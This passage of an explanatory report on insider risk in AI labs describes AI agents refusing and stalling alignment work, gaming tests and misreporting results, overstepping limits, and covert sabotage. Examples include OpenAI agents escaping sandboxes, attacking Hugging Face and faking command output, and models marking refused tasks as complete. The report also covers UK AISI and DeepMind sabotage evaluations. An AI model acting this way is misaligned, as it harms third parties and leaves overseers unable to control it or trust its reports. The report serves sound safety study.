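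Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, identified him as Tian Keyu. ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had sabotaged the team's training by manipulating code. According to TechNode, ByteDance also demanded a public apology. The company said that Tian had acted because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and that it sued because he kept denying involvement.

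The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng. The report adds that he forfeited his wages. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as his three years of intern pay plus some legal costs, so the payment and the forfeited wages may be the same money. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

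That month Tian gave his own version on a podcast. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leaders had done nothing about it. He said he then used a program that GPT had helped him write to do the same to the new intern. He admits this was wrong, but denies that he wanted the computing power for himself. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 字母榜, reports that when Tian was asked whether his actions and the new intern's were alike, he said they were not, because the new intern had administrator rights and had acted more openly.

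Within 13 hours, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicts him. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), from another Chinese business site, says five of them signed it. By their account, the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project whose training kept failing. Training recovered only when the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of a language model that was one of its components. The team later found that somebody had altered the copy in its shared folder. After ByteDance moved resources to a video-generation project called Goku, training began to fail there too. Runs stopped without explanation, and the same code worked one day and not the next. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause.

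On July 30 a team member happened to find altered PyTorch code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The colleagues say that the next day they found code for disrupting training in Tian's personal folder. They also say he had been taking part in the meetings about the faults, which would mean that one of the 2024 rumors was true.

A more serious allegation in the statement is that Tian gave the team PixArt, an open-source image generator, to test and presented it as the result of his own text-to-image project. The colleagues say he also had the system add a word to every request so that nobody could match its pictures to PixArt's. This would be a false research result, closer to a rigged safety test than to a broken training run. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published its report, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义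 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), a technology news item, warns that the claims come from one side only.

凤凰网科技 found that the three signatories it looked into had all worked at ByteDance, and that two were joint first authors on Goku. They were therefore in a position to know, but this does not confirm each claim. An award for breach of contract also does not establish how long the interference lasted.

If the colleagues are right about LlamaGen, the case also counts against Banerjee and Aarne's assumption that noise in a model's weights is easy to spot. The team could see that something was wrong but had no reason to suspect a finished component it had not trained.

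### The Beijing deletion

In the second, simpler case, an engineer whom Chinese reports call only Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas at a Beijing technology company. The technology news site IT之家 reports in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) that the company moved his department's data to new servers and told the staff that they no longer had permission to use the old ones. Everyone, including Wang, confirmed that they had received the notice, but his old login still worked.

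On the afternoon of September 3, 2024, Wang logged in to the old servers and looked for his department's folder, which was gone. He opened the AI games department's folder instead, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed, traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models that generate 3D objects from text and the data for training them. The department's research projects came to a halt.

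Wang said he had deleted the files by accident. Prosecutors disagreed, and used messages on his phone to show that he had long been doing private work on the company's machines, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), a local news report. He had wanted more room for his private work. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan for repairs. He lost his appeal on June 26, 2026. The case was Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

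The company had withdrawn Wang's permission without disabling his login, so he did not quite have legitimate access. LiteLLM made much the same mistake with its leaked master key. Ordinary account management would have stopped Wang, and the need for it follows from the supply-chain view as much as from the insider view.

### What the two cases can show

Both cases confirm that one junior person can stop the work of a whole AI team. They offer much less support for the fear of subversion, because neither man is accused of trying to change what a model would do for its users. One had a grievance, the other wanted disk space, and no executive or foreign government appears in either account.

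The punishments also vary so much that it is hard to rely on deterrence. Wang went to prison for damage that cost about 204,000 yuan to repair. ByteDance's action against Tian has been civil, and by October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a startup valued at $200 million.

Both cases came to light because something stopped working. At ByteDance, according to the colleagues, it took more than four months after the damage was noticed to recognize it as deliberate, even with engineers in three cities searching for the cause. A saboteur who left the training runs working and changed only what the model learned would not have set off a search.

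The known cases are subject to survivorship bias, because disruptive tampering is more likely to be discovered than quiet tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all insider tampering is quiet, and that companies discover 90 percent of the disruptive cases but only 5 percent of the quiet ones. Out of 100 cases, they would find 45 disruptive ones and 2.5 quiet ones, so about 95 percent of the known cases would be disruptive. The chance that two known cases were both disruptive would then be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, compared with 100 percent if quiet tampering never happened. Because these chances are so close, two disruptive cases provide almost no evidence about how common quiet tampering is.

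For the same reason, the lack of quiet cases is not evidence that skilled saboteurs are at work. On these figures, two disruptive cases are slightly more likely if quiet tampering does not exist, so they are very weak evidence against it. Any argument for worrying about hidden insiders has to be based on their access and motives.

The closest recorded case to covert tampering involves an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that its developers used for training. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety rules. Pliny had no inside access, and the backdoor is publicly known because Pliny wrote about it. This single example shows that a basic backdoor may not require a trusted person.

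To find out how common quiet tampering is, a company would have to examine randomly chosen training runs, including those where nothing seemed wrong. Even then, the tests could miss a backdoor, and the company might misread what it did find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research program that looked for backdoors in finished models. The program found that models also develop similar weaknesses on their own, from misleading patterns in their training data, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted ones. An investigator who found such a weakness would still have to show that somebody had planted it.

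## The view that AI agents are the new insiders

Most of what makes an employee dangerous in the insider view now also applies to AI agents. Developers give agents logins and let them write research code, run experiments and report the results. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The aim was to assess the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model's aims differ from what its developers intended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies instead of single models, which makes sense if the danger depends partly on what a company lets its agents access.

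*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo on US government agencies, applies the insider framework to AI. Under the standard US definitions, an insider is someone who has authorized access and does harm with it, whether through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake. An agent that does harm with its login on a classified network therefore fits, whatever it was trying to do. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programs that vet and monitor staff may not cover agents. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test agents in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and withdraw their access if they misbehave. The same reasoning applies to AI companies.

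They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, which overstates the likeness. Prosecutors cannot charge an agent, so the threat of prosecution, which Banerjee and Aarne expected to restrain some employees, does not apply. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a bad tendency in one copy is probably present in the rest. In other ways agents are easier to guard against. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store and search that text. It can also watch every command an agent issues and shut the agent down on suspicion alone, which few employees would put up with.

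Pistillo and colleagues draw their examples of misconduct, such as blackmail and sabotage, mainly from research settings, and acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. More direct evidence came in July 2026, when agents being tested at several organizations attacked real systems.

### Hijacked agents and agents acting on their own

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions where the agent will read them, for example in a web page or a code comment. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The LiteLLM attacker of October 2026 used a simpler method, taking over the system that ran the company's agents and using the agents' token. In both cases an outsider causes the harm by using the agent's access. The usual precautions against outsiders, such as narrow permissions and distrust of text from unknown sources, still help.

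When an agent acts on its own, no outsider is directing it. Its developer gives it a task, and it either uses means that the instructions forbid or pursues something else. Screening its inputs would achieve little, because the inputs are legitimate. Agents that behave this way would be a new class of insider, rather than a new route for existing attackers, as hijacked agents are.

No outside attacker took part in the OpenAI incident, so the agents were acting on their own. The distinction between acting on their own and acting under direction became somewhat less clear once they began to take assignments from one another.

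### OpenAI's package mirror, May to July 2026

OpenAI runs many training tasks and tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep agents off the internet and out of the company's other systems. Agents still need outside software, so OpenAI let them install it from a package mirror, a self-hosted copy of a product called Artifactory. OpenAI published a technical report on what followed in late August 2026. It also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

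The trouble began on May 8, during ordinary training, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach them through the mirror and failed, but left a file there in the process. On May 12 another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it wrote a note to the mirror asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own. They left these messages using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they did not need a security flaw.

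By May 26, agents were using a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared login into administrator access to the mirror. ExploitGym is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents created lasting accounts for themselves and ran their own commands on the mirror over the next eight days. Their traffic became so heavy that the mirror stopped working late on July 4.

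OpenAI took the mirror offline on July 5, built a new one, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the route to administrator access. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and later that day they set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Removing the shared login did not prevent this because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, an agent could create the folders with the minimal permissions it needed to install packages.

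The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI researchers. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On July 11 agents used stolen access and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of linked machines. They copied four private code repositories and private benchmark data. On July 13 an agent altered a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

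On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror. They used it to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. The same day, an agent taking ExploitGym took over the connections to a live test target.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem well before this.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
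|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the mirror as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The mirror's failure, then an unauthorized account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in | They rebuilt the mirror and restarted the tests two days later |
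| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs after about five and a half hours, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the break-in as a flaw in the mirror and restarted tests of a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The Decoder counted at least a week between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's realization that its own models were responsible, but the delay was almost ten weeks if counted from the first note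 on the mirror.

### The replaced benchmark image

The part of the incident closest to covert tampering began on July 9 and played no role in the attack on Hugging Face. It involved a container image, or packaged program, from CyberGym, a benchmark very similar to ExploitGym. OpenAI's systems trusted this image as a source of test targets. An agent made the mirror store, under the same name, a different image that the agent controlled. Any job that later requested the trusted image could have received the replacement.

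The agent was trying to pass its own test. If its assigned target restarted from the replacement, the agent would control the target and could complete the task. OpenAI confirmed that the swap in the mirror's cache had worked, but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the replacement.

Wijk and colleagues found much the same in the agents' transcripts. Agents had built altered copies of many test targets, making the copies vulnerable to the attack the task demanded, and had placed some of them in the mirror's cache. The agents still had to get the mirror to serve them. Some volunteered to crash their own targets in the hope that an altered copy would load instead, although they would almost certainly fail if it didn't. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed.

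If it had, the effect would have been like swapping easy prompts into the 500-prompt safety test. The harness would have recorded a real success, but against the wrong target. But the error would have run in the opposite direction, because ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack software. An inflated score makes the model look more dangerous and would tend to make a company more cautious. Someone trying to get a dangerous model released would want a lower score, and the same control over test targets could probably have produced that too.

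The message board could distort the scores even without a swapped image. A benchmark score normally measures what one agent can do alone, but these agents shared discoveries and files, and some with identical tasks formed teams. A pass might therefore have reflected the work of dozens of agents. The usual standard error formula also assumes that results don't influence each other, which was no longer true.

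### Unsolved tasks and the search for a way to cheat

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

Many of these tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. The share of tasks that nobody has solved is smaller than that, so if both figures are right, some of the recorded successes must have used a forbidden method.

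An agent proves success by submitting a secret string, called a flag, that it takes from the target. Within hours of starting the main July board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked nothing else. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate.

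Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for task solutions, and The Decoder also says they wanted to steal them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The researchers had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier attempts were for about 30 percent. The researchers had little time to check these labels, and the two motives overlap. Under both explanations, the agents wanted a passing score.

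Training had encouraged this behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which the site's controls did not allow, so it took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the incident, this kind of probing increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

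### Agents as conspirators

An executive who wants to corrupt a model needs engineers to help, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. The July incident suggests that this safeguard is much weaker when the helpers are agents. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

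A few agents objected. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it."

These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, although many of the others may never have encountered the board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agents' willingness to cooperate may therefore depend a good deal on how OpenAI trained one model. Wijk and colleagues note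 that agents may also have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, in which case they were partly hijacking one another.

### The British tests, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident from July 25 to 28, 2026. According to its incident report, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, though most of them came from one long episode. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

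In that episode, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the XZ project, and this agent tried something similar in a few days. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed traffic leaving through a network that hides its origin, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

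The setup was partly to blame, because in several runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as calling it uncertain whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

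Later tests suggest that the problem did not end with those models. AISI reported on September 28 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both can be true, since a model can break fewer restrictions overall and still carry out more attacks of one kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting. Conversely, a model that behaves badly in a simulation might not do so on a real network.

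Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into outside systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, the method attackers used against LiteLLM's users. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

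The agent in the British case was an outsider to the open-source project, and Anthropic's models were outsiders to the systems they entered. These incidents are evidence that agents can mount supply-chain attacks by themselves. They are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with access its own developer had given it.

### Tampering in order to pass

The image swap at OpenAI involved that kind of access, at least at the start, and it counts as tampering because it was unauthorized and deliberate. The agents' purpose is unusually clear because they wrote down their reasons. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face).

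The agents hid their actions from the automated scorer but were otherwise fairly open. At least 20 percent of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts. Agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain false output as a result. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible, since a log can faithfully record false output, but that output would still mislead a reviewer.

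Agents rarely reasoned about fooling people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent changed Hugging Face's private code and labeled the change a harmless diagnostic. The deception in the British incident was worse, because the agent invented people to deceive a human reviewer.

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report an agent that set out to corrupt a future model. The agents' plans extended only to passing their tests or helping other agents pass. The incident is therefore poor evidence that agents will secretly plant backdoors or loyalties, and separate tests are needed to find out whether models sabotage research when it doesn't help them or other agents pass a test. The cheating still affected a model. OpenAI's training process rewarded a copied library as if the agent had written it, and the model learned to look for more shortcuts. A developer can therefore end up with skewed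 reward data even when no human or AI intended to skew it.

The agents were also unusual insiders. They were test subjects in sandboxes with few permissions, and they had to break through several barriers to reach anything important. An agent that writes training code for a research team has far more access from the start. But it normally has an ordinary task and working safeguards, whereas ExploitGym's agents were told to hack something. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. That result is reassuring about the same agents in a product, but it does not directly measure what a research agent would do when given a difficult experiment and a deadline.

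The supply-chain view plausibly explains much of this incident. Many jobs shared one login, the mirror was exposed to all of them, and staff let the test continue after tracing the June alert to it. OpenAI has since tightened network access and expanded its monitoring. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incident gives their view some support, because OpenAI blocked one route on July 6 and the agents had found another by July 8.

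For covert tampering, the slow response is probably more worrying. These agents posted tens of thousands of messages, crashed a shared service and described their plans in plain words, yet OpenAI still needed three alerts and a victim's announcement to see what was happening. An agent that made one small change to a reward file would have given OpenAI's staff much less to notice. The known cases of misbehaving agents have the same survivorship bias as those of human insiders.

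Agents at least leave a record that a company can search for covert misconduct. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for it. People cannot read that much text, so AI models do the reviewing. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

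OpenAI also limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Only OpenAI's account supports the finding that no job ran the replaced image from July 14 to 20. By July 19, agents had administrator access to a cluster that ran the mirror, so they could have deleted or edited the messages stored there fairly easily. The investigators worked from a copy of the messages made on July 20.

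## The view that cheating and error matter more than covert sabotage

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to pass a test. People who doubt that current models secretly sabotage research see this as typical. To sabotage an experiment covertly, a model has to aim for it to fail, find a change nobody will notice, and not disclose it afterward. Cheating only requires a model to have learned that high scores earn rewards, and a mistake requires no motive.

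Researchers at Google DeepMind come close to this view in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. They conclude that Google's current Gemini models don't seem to be misaligned in any coherent way, but that their "overeagerness" makes them risky to leave unsupervised. An overeager model crosses limits that its user would obviously want it to respect in order to complete its task. If overeagerness is the main problem, a company gains more from checking all of its agents' research than from searching for covert sabotage.

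### Bad research without a saboteur

Some of the best evidence of careless work comes from the developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which the company released in June, lists ways the model fell short of human researchers. The model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, claimed to have tested some work from end to end when it hadn't, and announced a security problem based on a test it never ran. It also tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

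Overeagerness can produce false records too. In a simulated audit, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the company had blocked the usual command for security reasons. The model found another employee's GitHub token on the system, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. The change would have appeared under the name of an employee who knew nothing about it. A saboteur might want that false attribution, but this model was only trying to submit the change its user had asked for.

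Cheating also occurs in safety research. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an alignment research problem. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, far more than human researchers did, but they also found ways to hack the reward. A company that judges research by a single score has to work out how much of the gain is real.

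Evidence from real use also supports this view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model did this to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. However, monitoring can miss such behavior, and Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

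### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI has looked for sabotage directly by giving models the opportunity and watching what they do. The first published round, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model simulated the staff, files and command results, using an adapted version of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool.

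Every task was to change, improve or monitor an AI model's behavior. The assistant could leave that model unchanged, or push it toward the assistant's own values, by doing the task badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the work (for example, making a model less inclined to preserve itself) and the activity, such as writing training data or summarizing results. They also varied whether the work would alter the assistant and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

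An AI grader flagged a few runs as sabotage. People read a sample of these runs and judged every one a false alarm, mainly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues therefore found no sabotage in any of the four models, although the evidence on GPT-5 is weaker because they could not read its full reasoning.

The researchers did find many open refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models objected to some research aims, for instance arguing that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping train themselves, or to making such broad changes without human approval. Removing the threat to the assistant did not change the overall refusal rate, so self-preservation is probably not the main explanation. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format the descriptions of these scenarios.

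A refusal delays safety research, but the researcher usually knows about it. When the models worked alone, however, those that refused often made no attempt at the task and used the command that marks it as complete. An automated pipeline that recorded only that signal would count the work as done.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on a later test, expanded to 297 scenarios, in which Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview worked alone throughout. Again, none of them sabotaged anything unprompted, and the runs that the grader flagged were false positives. The two newest models almost never refused, but Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran the tests, found that every model sometimes completed only part of a task. This view predicts both the incomplete work and the absence of sabotage.

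### When the sabotage has already begun

The same researchers also tested what models do when they take over work that is already being sabotaged. A separate model wrote realistic histories in which an agent had started to sabotage a task. The researchers cut these histories off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The model could point out the damage and repair it, or continue the sabotage.

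AISI repeated the test in June 2026 for Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, using the released versions of the older models and new methods for making the simulation realistic.

| Model | Continued the sabotage, first test | Continued the sabotage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
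| Mythos 5 | Not tested | 14% |

The two columns cannot be compared directly because both the models and the method changed. But in the June test, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview.

When the Mythos models continued the sabotage, they usually hid it. For cases where a model continued and the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage, AISI checked whether the model's own reasoning matched what it told the user. In the first test, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65 percent of these cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June the figure was 69 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for Opus 4.8. AISI doesn't know why the models differ.

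Someone who thinks sabotage is rare can object that a real model seldom takes over work in which another agent has already begun sabotage. AISI accepts that models may never meet such a situation in real use, but it is still concerned because one model may inherit another's work, a small piece of misconduct may grow into a larger one, and a single misaligned copy could draw in others by handing them its history. OpenAI's agents were already taking assignments from one another in July, so the last possibility is plausible. Still, these rates measure how well a model resists continuing sabotage that is already under way, and are little evidence of how often it would start sabotage itself.

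### Gram and the honeypots

In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind ran Gemini models through 17 simulated scenarios in which sabotage would be advantageous. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and in up to 8 percent when the model running the simulation tried to provoke them. The researchers then investigated the causes of the misbehavior.

Much of this came from two kinds of overeagerness. Sometimes a Gemini model noticed that the situation was fictional and played the rogue AI the story seemed to call for. In other cases it pursued its goal so hard that it ignored unstated limits.

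To separate such causes, an AI "investigator" rebuilt a scenario in a fixed form and changed one detail at a time. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Sabotage fell from 6.2 percent to 0.2 percent when the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. It fell further when the investigator removed phrases that described the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to drop close to zero when the scenarios became more realistic and no longer nudged the models toward misbehavior.

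This may not make the original rate harmless. One of the paper's authors, replying to comments on the post about this work, argued that a model so sensitive to particular phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never avoid every phrase that triggers the behavior. Real companies do write documents about replacing their models, and an agent with access to company files may read them.

A second set of tests, called "honeypots", avoided much of the artificiality by using real code from Google's internal alignment research. The tasks offered a natural opportunity to weaken a safeguard. In one, the model reviewed an upgrade to a system that monitors models like itself. Without special prompts, none of the three Gemini models tested schemed. The researchers also tried ten prompts that encouraged a model to think about its situation or act more independently, but only two led to scheming,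 and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When they gave that model a hidden goal, it sabotaged more often in every honeypot, so the tests could detect a saboteur. For Gemini, this is probably the best evidence that unprompted sabotage is rare, since the code was real and the tasks themselves seldom made the models suspect a test.

### A scenario in which one model did sabotage research

A few weeks later, the same family of models produced the clearest counterexample. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an alignment project at Google DeepMind in which the project lead had overruled the research agent's objection to an experiment and restricted its right to post objections. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work. In the run the paper describes most fully, it made the training do nothing, let the job finish normally and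 reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly in one of its 20 runs, and ten other models never did. Open interference was much more common. Nine of the other models each put the work on hold or changed it without permission in 5 to 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team.

The researchers searched for a scenario that would produce bad behavior and adjusted it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. So 11 in 20 is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages research, and other models might also behave badly in a scenario tuned to them. Twenty clean runs are also weak evidence, since a model that covertly sabotaged 14 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing 20 clean ones.

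The honeypot results and this scenario can be reconciled. DeepMind's researchers had to add a prompt before a Gemini model would scheme, whereas Lynch and colleagues built a similar push into the agent's history, in which it had worked on the project for two months, served as its unofficial technical lead and had an unresolved dispute. Together, the results suggest that sabotage is rare in ordinary work but can become common in an unusual situation. How much that matters depends on how often agents will be overruled on something they have argued about, which nobody has measured.

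### When learning to cheat leads to sabotage

Reward hacking may also cause sabotage, in which case it would be hard to treat the two as rival explanations. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to deceive people and fake compliance with safety rules, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. This is closer to research sabotage than the image swap at OpenAI, because it damaged the research instead of helping the model pass a test.

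Training on human feedback only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming, which is most of what a research agent does. Inoculation prompting worked much better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, and deception and sabotage fell dramatically. Strict warnings against hacking increased both. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general only when its cheating goes against instructions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now uses the technique when training Claude, in case some hacking goes unnoticed.

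Outsiders cannot repeat this on Claude, because its weights and training methods are private. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried it on four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described the possible hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most of the training runs. The wider misalignment was inconsistent. Two training runs of one small model differed only in their random starting point, but the model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials after one run and 39 percent after the other.

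Golechha and colleagues also tried teaching the models about the hacks through invented articles and papers. Two of the four models became more misaligned after this, before they had any chance to cheat. The original study reported no such effect. Some of the damage may therefore come from learning about cheating rather than doing it.

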